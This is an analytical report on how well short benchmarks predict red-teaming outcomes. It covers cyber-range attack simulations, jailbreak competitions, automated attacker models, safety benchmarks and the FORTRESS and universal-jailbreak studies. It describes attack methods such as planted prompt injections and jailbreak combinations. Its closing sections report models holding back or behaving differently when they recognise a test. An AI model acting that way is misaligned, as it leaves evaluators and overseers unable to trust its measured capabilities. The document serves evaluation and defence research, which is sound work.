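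With only ten runs per model, luck can affect the results a lot. For a model that finishes 3 of 10, the 95% interval for its true completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Two models that both truly finish 45% of their runs would differ by three or more out of ten about a quarter of the time. The newer Mythos checkpoint is probably stronger, though, because it also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the April version never completed. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can change the estimate as much as a new release can. So a developer can't assume that an early checkpoint's range result holds for the version it ships.

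### Individual tasks and whole operations

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI models, has private tests of both kinds. Its Atomic suite contains well-defined tasks in attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading detection. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes longer scenarios in which each step has preconditions and depends on earlier ones. Unlike the Atomic tasks, which measure individual skills, these scenarios also test whether a model can plan a sequence of steps and change course.

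Irregular tested Beam with private challenges in these areas. As Reflection AI reports, the model's average success was between 43% and 60% across the categories of individual tasks, and it completed no scenario from end to end. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help on narrow tasks but did not materially change the threat. Two other reports, Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, give figures for stronger models:

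| Model | Individual tasks, by category | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 43% to 60% | None completed |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Networks 79%, software flaws 80% | None completed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Networks 94%, software flaws 85%, evasion 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Networks 100%, software flaws 100%, evasion 52% | 59% |

GPT-5.2-Codex scored at least 19 points higher in both of its categories than Beam did in its best one, but neither model completed any scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on software flaws and 15 points higher on networks, yet it scored 27% on the scenarios. Irregular may have changed some challenges between the tests, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a straight line through the first two models' results would have predicted a scenario score of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol.

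### Success over 32 steps

Much of this pattern follows from multiplying the chances of success at each step, as with the biology pathways. If an attack has 32 independent steps, each with the same chance p, and the first failure ends the run, then

P(complete run) = p³²

With p = 0.95, a model that succeeds at 19 steps out of 20 would finish about 19% of runs. To raise the completion rate from 10% to 70%, p has to rise from 93.1% to 98.9%, a gain of less than six points that would be easy to miss on a short benchmark.

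In practice a failure rarely ends the run, because the model can notice the error and try again. If each step allows k independent tries, the chance of getting through it rises to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of a complete run becomes

P(complete run) = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]³²

| Success per try | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 12% |
| 80% | Under 0.1% | 27% | 77% |
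| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | Over 99% |

In this calculation, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time and always gets a second try does better than one that succeeds 95% of the time but gives up after one failure. Recovering from failure can matter more than skill at individual steps, and scores from single attempts at short tasks barely measure that ability. The rows do not correspond directly to the scores in the previous table, because an exercise may contain several steps and many steps on a range are easier than any exercise.

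Models use the extra tries. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the range when it reached the 100-million-token limit. In earlier work, AISI and Irregular found that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do, and that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with larger budgets.

The assumption of independence can also fail in the opposite direction. If a model doesn't know how to get past a particular obstacle, its tenth try will probably fail like its first. An average success rate of 95% per step over many runs is therefore compatible with any completion rate from zero to 95%. The completion rate is 95% if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, and zero if every run has at least one failure, which is possible because 32 steps with a 5% failure rate produce an average of 1.6 failures per run.

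The range results contain a hint of such obstacles. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, the average number of steps completed would be

average steps = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

Solving this for p from each model's reported average gives the number of complete runs that the simple model predicts:

| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Complete runs predicted, of 10 | Complete runs observed |
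|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

The simple model predicts about nine complete runs in total, and AISI observed four. Thirty runs are too few to be conclusive, but this shortfall would be expected if a few late steps were much harder than the rest. GLM-5.2's runs suggest the same. On average it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, where it stalled. AISI cautions that a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. A short exercise on that skill could help to tell these causes apart, so short tests can be useful even when they predict the outcome of the whole attack badly.

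### Whether short scores put models in the right order

Scores on short exercises overstate what a model can do in a full attack, but developers could still use them to rank models. If a new model scores no higher than the previous one on short exercises, perhaps it will get no further in a full attack simulation either.

Short exercises and full attack simulations rank models in the same order when the models differ widely in capability. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the leading US models rank in the same order on ExploitBench as on the cyber range. In Irregular's tests, no model completed more scenarios than one that clearly outscored it on individual tasks.

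Models with similar scores on short tasks can still perform differently on the range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks at all four difficulty levels, but on the range it fell five steps behind and did only as well as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest cyber models even when it came out. V4-Pro probably did better than Sonnet 4.5 on the short tasks, although AISI does not give Sonnet 4.5's short-task score in that comparison.

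Irregular independently found the same weakness. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it judges GLM-5.2's technical depth on individual tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those three models did better on CyScenarioBench, where GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but failed to progress further and completed no scenario.

In all of these mismatches, open-weight models do worse on the full simulations than closed models with the same scores on the short exercises. Developers of closed models may train them more heavily for long tasks with software tools, which would fit the agentic component that Epoch AI found in its benchmark data. Part of the gap may also come from the testing, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. In either case, a forecast fitted on closed models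 would probably be too high for open-weight ones.

The way testers divide a task can change how models rank, even in tests that don't use a cyber range. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* gives an example from the early results of the public benchmark Cybench. When models had to solve each challenge unaided, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 17.5%. When testers split the challenges into smaller questions and supplied the steps, o1-preview came first. These models are old, but the problem remains because any short exercise leaves out some of the work of deciding what to do next.

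For cyber offence, a developer does not need to rely on the short score for long, because a range is cheap to run once built. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten runs cost about $850. On short tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved reliably, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task. At that rate, the 70 tasks in AISI's comparison would cost about $1,060. Paying experts to design a new range costs more, and developers have to do it again each time models become too capable for the old one.

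### What saturation has ended

The short exercises have quickly become too easy for models. No model could complete AISI's expert tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them a year later. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the hardest individual tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* cites the saturation of established benchmarks as a reason for moving to real systems.

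On easier tasks, the leading models were hard to tell apart in the spring of 2026. UC Today noted that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks and that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had similar results. But in the full attack simulation, Mythos Preview was six steps ahead of Opus 4.6.

AISI keeps its short suite useful by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens. It uses the suite to estimate time horizons like METR's, but for 80% reliability instead of 50%. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, the estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very uncertain at the upper end, and they depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The limit makes models comparable over time, but attackers would not follow it, so the capped score is becoming a weaker measure of what a model could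 do for an attacker.

Many older exercises can no longer rank frontier models because those models score near the maximum. They can still rank weaker models, as AISI's comparison of open-weight models shows. On newer public tests, even the strongest models still have room to improve. They reached the most severe outcome on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

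Even a benchmark that is far from saturated can miss improvement in full attack simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 51% and 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, which leave plenty of room for improvement, while the scenario score more than doubled. A developer who had dropped the two nearly saturated categories and kept only evasion would have seen a gain of one percentage point.

### From simulated networks to real ones

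Success on a range is also an imperfect measure of how a model would do in a real attack, because AISI's ranges have no active defenders and don't penalise the model for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI agents that defend the network. The attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without these defenders and 0% to 55% of the time with them. A model's range score may therefore overstate its chances against a well-run company, just as the short exercises overstated its chances on the range.

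Results also differ between ranges. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on half of the range challenges, although no model of its generation finished The Last Ones. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an open set of tests with 110 flaws in 15 web applications and eight simulated company networks. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks, and its results varied between repeated runs.

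When Liu and colleagues also gave the systems hints about where the weaknesses were and what kind they were, GPT-5.5's success rate doubled to 33.0% on the web tasks and rose to 46.3% inside the networks. Short exercises give a model some of the same information by design, since it already knows that there is something to find and roughly where. Some of the systems found real flaws that were not on the scoring list, so a fixed answer key can also understate a capable model's ability.

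Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closest to the work of a human red team. Its challenges each give the model a goal on real, current software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. This increase from 15% to 38% is much closer to the improvement on CyScenarioBench than to the small changes on the individual tasks, which suggests that long scenarios better predict performance on real systems. However, the comparison covers only two models, both from OpenAI.

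Irregular had also sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions matched the results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the hard challenges (39%) than the medium ones (30%). Only the results at the top level were as expected, with neither model solving any of those challenges. If specialists cannot reliably predict which real targets will be hard for a model, a developer should be careful about assuming that failure on one set of tasks rules out success on a set that looks harder.

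## Capability scores and resistance to attack

A company that has tested a new model's general capabilities still needs to know how well the model's refusals and filters resist attack. It would save money if the capability scores it already has also predicted this. Higher capability could plausibly make a model either more or less resistant. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request. But it may also be better at following an attacker's complicated instructions, and its answers will be more useful to the attacker when it does.

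### A competition with 22 models

Gray Swan and AISI ran a public competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 models, and participants did not know which one they were attacking. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools and a rule the agent had to follow, such as not revealing another patient's medical records. Participants won by making the agent break the rule.

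*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes, so roughly 3.4% of attempts worked. The paper gives an attack success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Participants broke every model on every targeted behaviour, so the success rate per behaviour was 100% for all models. The rate per session differed between models, and Anthropic's Claude models were the hardest to break. Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they addressed the agent directly and in 27.1% when they planted instructions in material that the agent would read.

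The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. They compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate against it of attacks that had originally worked on other models. More capable models tended to resist somewhat better, but the paper calls the correlation limited and gives no coefficient. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities, yet o3-mini was much easier to break. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but it was not proportionally more robust.

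The comparison of the two small OpenAI models may overstate o4-mini's resistance to attackers who can adapt. o4-mini was not in the competition, so the replayed attacks were never tuned to it. The same problem affects the whole GPQA comparison to a lesser degree, since replayed attacks measure how well a model resists methods that people developed on other models.

### When the attacker is also a model

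Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger relation using a different design. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, they used models as the attackers, so they could measure the capability of both attacker and target. They trained 22 open models further to stop them refusing to attack, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Each attacker used four automated methods that imitate how people persuade a model to comply. It had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as broken if any try succeeded. For each pair, they kept the result of the best method.

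The study measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score (rank correlation above 0.84). Success against targets declined only gradually as their scores approached the strongest attacker's, about 62%, then fell rapidly once targets scored higher than that attacker.

The curve accounts for 83% of the variation between targets, but only after Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models from Meta. These models were much harder to break than their scores suggested. The researchers attribute this to heavy safety training, which suggests that a developer's choices could override the trend. Later Llama models were not unusually hard to break for their scores.

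To describe the relation, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to each target, which has roughly this form:

logit(success rate) = a + b × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)]

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which converts a number between 0 and 1 into one that can take any value. The term in square brackets is the capability gap. The slope b sets how strongly attack success depends on that gap, and a sets how often attacks work when attacker and target are equally capable, so better safety training should lower a.

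The formula helps explain the competition's result. The table uses invented values, a = 0.5 and b = 2, for three targets with equally good safety training. The first attacker has the same score as the strongest attacking model in the study. The second scores 89.8%, the score Panfilov and colleagues use for a human attacker in a forecast.

| Attacker's score | Target scoring 45% | Target scoring 70% | Target scoring 85% |
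|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 87% | 45% | 12% |
| 89.8% | 99% | 96% | 80% |

The weaker attacker's success rate falls by 75 percentage points from the least to the most capable target. The stronger attacker's falls by only 19 points, and most of that difference would no longer show with a few more attempts.

### Why both results can hold

The competition compared models by their GPQA scores, which measure only the models' side of the capability gap. The attackers were a large group of people with prize money at stake, immediate feedback and many attempts. If they were more capable than all 22 models, the formula predicts that they would break every model and that capability would explain little of the difference between models. The rest of the difference would come from safety training, which could differ between o3-mini and o4-mini even if they were equally capable.

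The two studies also used different tasks. Panfilov and colleagues tested whether a model would answer harmful requests, while many successful attacks in the competition used instructions planted in documents or web pages. An agent may obey such an instruction because it cannot identify who gave it, and more scientific knowledge would not obviously help with that. The capability gap is a plausible explanation for the different results, but neither study tested it by comparing human and automated attackers on the same targets.

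A later experiment shows how much the attacker matters when the target stays the same. In *CART*, a Microsoft Research study, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) used seven current models as both attackers and judges to test Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. They paired each attacker with each judge, for 49 runs. Kimi's average failure rate was 12.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the attacker and 57.8% when GPT-5.5 was. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation between runs, and the choice of judge for only 5.6%. A capability score for Kimi could not have predicted its failure rate without information about the attacker.

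Some of that variation may come from models' tendency to avoid writing attacks, which Panfilov and colleagues had removed from their models through training. "Failure" in this experiment also includes invented facts and needless refusals, so the failure rates do not measure safeguards alone.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. This forecast is less certain than their results for automated attackers, because an exam score is a poor measure of a person's skill at attacking models. In their data, scores on social science subjects such as psychology predicted attackers' success better than scores on science and technology. People can also share methods and use strong models as tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that human experts and attack algorithms can still consistently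 get around the safeguards on frontier models, although developers' work on robustness has greatly increased the effort this takes.

If a developer uses the same attacking model every year, the attack success rate will probably fall as its own models become more capable and the capability gap shifts in their favor, even if attackers with newer tools can break them just as easily. The developer would need to upgrade the attacker along with the target. Panfilov and colleagues also recommend testing how well each new model attacks others before releasing it, because a strong new attacker increases the risk to systems already in use.

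### What safety benchmarks measured in 2024

In an older study, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They extracted the first principal component from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used it as a general capability score. This component captured 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the general capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

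| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Refusing harmful requests under attack | Three sets of attacks on HarmBench | −0.43 to −0.28 |
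| Lacking hazardous knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked general ability. A company could raise these scores by training a larger model and present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

The last two rows matter most for forecasting red-team results. A general ability score predicts a model's WMDP result very well, because more capable models know more in general, including about hazardous subjects, but it predicts resistance to attack poorly. Ren and colleagues treat correlations weaker than 0.4 as low, and the correlations for two of the three attack sets are below that level. With 26 models, the sampling error is large enough that the true correlation for those two sets could be zero.

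The negative sign means that more capable models resisted the attacks slightly less well. Panfilov and colleagues cite the study as agreeing with their own finding that capable targets are harder to break, but they seem to have misread the sign. The two results may differ because of the weakest models. Ren and colleagues included some very small models, and Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that weak models often fail to produce harmful answers because they lack the ability. Such models can look well guarded, as they can on Gray Swan's rubrics for Beam. As models improve from a very low level, they may first become easier to exploit and only later become better at refusing.

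All 26 models are now old, and the attacks were fixed texts that did not adapt to each model's replies, so these correlations may not hold when red-teaming a current model.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues returned to the question with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They averaged each model's results on GPQA and MMLU, a general knowledge test, into a knowledge score. Across 20 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer service tasks. Across 21 models, its correlation with safety on a jailbreak test was only 0.08. The test used 50 forbidden requests and three published jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request that get past a model's refusals.

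When Wang and colleagues expanded the jailbreak comparison to 41 models, the correlation rose to 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. More knowledgeable models may therefore be slightly safer under attack, but the correlation is much too weak for capability scores to replace jailbreak tests.

The audit also compared safety benchmarks with one another. Two of them measure quite different things:

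- R-Judge gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether the behaviour was unsafe.
- AgentHarm asks the model to carry out harmful tasks with tools and scores how much of each task it completes.

Across 18 models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised on R-Judge had almost no correlation with its safety on AgentHarm (+0.02). Among the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which suggested that models that refused harmful tasks also flagged harmless records as dangerous. That earlier result was probably due to chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

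R-Judge's main score has a separate fault. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

With π = 0.527, this comes to 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A benchmark described as a safety benchmark can therefore fail as a predictor because of its scoring rule alone.

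AgentHarm predicted the jailbreak test much better. To remove the effect of knowledge, Wang and colleagues ranked the models on each test, subtracted the rank predicted by the knowledge score, and correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. The same calculation gave −0.11 for R-Judge and 0.21 for InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey planted instructions. So a safeguard benchmark can improve on knowledge scores in predicting another safeguard test, but only if the two measure closely related behaviours.

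That condition is also the main limit on the result. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and they use graders built on OpenAI models. A high correlation between them shows mainly that two tests of the same tendency agree. The jailbreak test is also automated and uses fixed attacks, so the correlation does not establish that AgentHarm predicts what a human red team would find.

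The estimate is imprecise. When Wang and colleagues allowed for the similarity of models from the same developer, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models could not run AgentHarm, and if both had scored as very safe on it, the interval would have included zero. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score of the 18 models in the main comparison, so its apparent safety may partly be incompetence.

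### Turning expert attacks into a benchmark

Red-teamers' work can also become a cheap test. For *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) asked experienced red-teamers to probe several leading models in March and April 2025 and then write single prompts designed to get past the models' safeguards. The prompts cover CBRN weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and financial and other crime. Of the 1,010 prompts, 500 are public.

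Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains content that would help someone do harm. Three AI judges answer the questions by majority vote. If the judges answer yes to three of six questions, the answer gets 50 points, and a model's risk score is its average over all the prompts. Each harmful prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, which reveals whether a model gets a low risk score by refusing everything. Here are some results from Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard:

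| Model | Risk score, out of 100 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 21% |
| o3 | 16 | 7% |
| o4-mini | 21 | 5% |
| o3-mini | 30 | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 62 | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74 | Under 1% |

These scores do not follow capability. GPT-4o and its smaller version score almost the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's risk score is almost three times that of its predecessor, though it also refuses far fewer harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from 2026, scored about 21 without extended reasoning, worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. o3-mini and o4-mini rank in the same order as in the replayed competition attacks, which makes it less likely that o4-mini looked stronger there only because no participant had attacked it.

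Knight and colleagues cite Virology Capabilities Test results that place o3 at the 94th percentile of expert virologists and a late-2024 version of GPT-4o at the 53rd. On FORTRESS, o3's risk score is about a third of GPT-4o's. Anyone who expected the model with the higher virology score to be less resistant to attack would have been wrong about these two models.

How the red-teamers wrote the prompts may affect the ranking. Prompts developed against one model tend to work better on that model and its relatives. Knight and colleagues tried to spread this effect evenly by drawing about a fifth of the prompts from work on each of four developers' models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) and the last fifth from work on other developers' models. They could not do the same for models released later, so a new model's low score may be partly due to attackers now using different methods.

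### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

FORTRESS and AgentHarm are fixed tests, but they could still predict what a red team finds if they rank models the same way adaptive testing does.

Even among fixed tests, results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) reports tests of ten models on 200 CBRN-related prompts in three forms. The median attack success rate was 33.8% for plain requests, 51.5% for disguised ones and 86.0% for the strongest prepared attack. Rates also varied widely between models, from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model. On prompts from FORTRESS, disguising the wording made no significant difference, perhaps because red-teamers had already written those prompts to deceive.

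Zhang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive testing directly on seven models from 2026. In the fixed condition, a program sent stored prompts from existing benchmarks and collections of known risks. In the adaptive condition, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote such prompts and invented new ones, using the results of earlier rounds. A program chose which of 12 risk categories to test next. For each category r with n tests and f failures so far, it drew a random number

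θᵣ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tested the category with the highest draw. A category with eight failures in ten tests has an average draw of 0.75, an untested one 0.5, and one with a single failure in ten about 0.17. The program therefore spends most of its effort on known weaknesses but keeps checking places it has barely explored.

Adaptive testing found more failures than fixed prompts in every model tested both ways. The gap was largest for agents with tools. Fixed prompts found almost no failures in these agents, too few to rank the models, while adaptive testing found substantial failure rates in every model.

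The fixed prompts were also less accurate for some models than for others. On the harmful-request benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 looked robust against the fixed prompts, but its failure rate rose considerably under adaptive testing. Grok 4.3's failure rate rose less because much of its weakness had already shown up on the fixed prompts. The models' ranking changed again between ordinary prompts and agent tasks, so even an adaptive test in one setting may not predict results in another.

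The size of these gaps calls for caution because testing that concentrates on known weaknesses will produce a higher failure rate than testing that works through a list, even on the same model. On the harmful-request benchmarks, many of the adaptive failures were needless refusals, invented facts or false claims about the model's identity, and successful jailbreaks were among the rarer kinds. The study shows that replaying old prompts misses many failures, but not how many of those are breaches of safeguards.

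### Random attacks against an expert's choices

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, provides more encouraging evidence for cheap safeguard tests. The team collected 67 attack techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, that testers can combine in many ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The tests covered cyber offence and four kinds of weapons risk, with 72 harmful requests in each of the five domains. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

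| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random search and the expert's attacks ranked Grok and Gemini in the same order, and neither found a universal jailbreak for the other two models. Within Grok and Gemini, the same domains were weakest under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones.

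The random search was a poor measure of how weak those points were. It succeeded with 6.3% of combinations on Grok, while the expert succeeded with 77%. For Gemini the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert's success rate was 12 times the random search's on Grok and 26 times on Gemini, so a developer could not forecast the expert's rate by multiplying the random search's by a constant.

The correlation also comes from only two models, and both methods used the same techniques, requests and AI graders. The graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample. The expert chose combinations in advance and did not adjust them to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later work because of their cost, though they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The result therefore supports using a cheap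 random search to predict the results of a better-chosen set of fixed attacks, but it does not show whether the search would predict the findings of a red team that adapts.

Timm and colleagues also estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cost is useful to forecast because it differs between models even when attackers eventually break all of them, as they did in the 2025 competition.

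### The developer's name as a rival predictor

Developers' results are fairly consistent across different safeguard tests. On FORTRESS, models from Google and DeepSeek had high risk scores, while OpenAI's o3 had a low one. About a year later, Zhang and colleagues found that newer Gemini and DeepSeek models were among the most vulnerable in all three of their test collections. Timm and colleagues found many universal jailbreaks for Gemini but none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessors of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table.

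Wang and colleagues compared seven developers with at least three models each. After they adjusted for knowledge scores, the developer accounted for 57% of the remaining variation in jailbreak safety. The groups are small, and the figure does not show which of a developer's practices are responsible. But companies choose how much to invest in refusal training and filters, which could explain why models with similar knowledge scores resist attack so differently.

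A safeguard benchmark should therefore predict red-teaming outcomes better than the developer's name alone does. Someone choosing between different companies' models might learn most of what the benchmark shows from how each company's previous model performed. A developer deciding whether to retest its own model cannot rely on the previous model's performance, because it needs to know what has changed since then.

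Such changes can be large and uneven across domains. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was at least as weak as the older one in the other four domains. A single safeguard score could have hidden the improvement in biology, and a general capability score would have given no reason to look for it. The correlation of 0.93 between random and expert attacks compares domains and companies at one point in time, not successive versions of a model, so it does not show whether a cheap test would detect such changes.

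## What a low score or a clean result leaves open

In Timm and colleagues' tests, neither 1,000 random attacks nor an expert's 500 produced a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a test can miss a rare failure if it is too short. A model can also score low on a capability benchmark because the testers used it badly, because it refused to answer, or because it recognised the test and held back. A clean result or a low score may therefore not be a good reason for a developer to skip further expert testing.

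### Weak elicitation

InterCode-CTF is a public benchmark of capture-the-flag exercises. Early attempts with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved up to 40% of them, according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025). Petrov, Volkov and two colleagues then spent five weeks on elicitation, mostly improving the agent software around the model, and reached 92% with the same model. Straightforward changes to the agent also raised success on Meta's CyberSecEval 2, from 5% to 100% on one type of task and from 24% to 76% on another.

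In March 2025 Petrov and Volkov ran a contest in which AI agents competed with human teams on 20 challenges. They set the difficulty so that one of their own agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the other six agents each solved 19. The team behind one of those four spent about 500 hours developing it and the team behind another spent 17, so good elicitation does not have to take long.

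A second contest a week later had 62 challenges that were more varied. Two of the agents that had tied at 19 took part, and one solved 20 challenges while the other solved 5. Petrov and Volkov, who ran the weaker agent, explain that its software could not work properly with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. That can't be the whole explanation, since the agent solved only 5 challenges and about 20 did not require external machines. The agents may also have run on different models.

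The two contests suggest that how much weak elicitation lowers a model's score varies with the agent and the tasks, so a developer can't correct a forecast by adding the same amount to every score and would have to do the thorough elicitation to find the right correction.

### Refusals that look like inability

A benchmark usually scores a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses questions on a test of hazardous knowledge can score low even if it could have answered them correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives two scores for each of four biology tests. The second counts every refusal as correct, which makes it an upper limit on what the model might have scored without refusing.

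| Test | Warning threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Only the third test's score crosses the threshold. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio scores its own tests differently, leaving out refused questions. That way, Astra would score 38/44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

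Counting refusals as correct answers can overstate a model's knowledge. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so its adjusted scores jumped. OpenAI attributes most of the jump to safety training. Anyone forecasting from the adjusted scores would have mistaken more frequent refusals for greater knowledge.

Mixing adjusted and unadjusted scores is worse still. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% on the tacit knowledge test before adjustment and 83.8% after. The card's chart shows the unadjusted score for GPT-5.4, while its text gives an adjusted 84.1% for the best of the new models. A reader who compared the two would see a gain of 19 points, although the adjusted scores differ by only 0.3 points.

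### Models that recognise the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each one was. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

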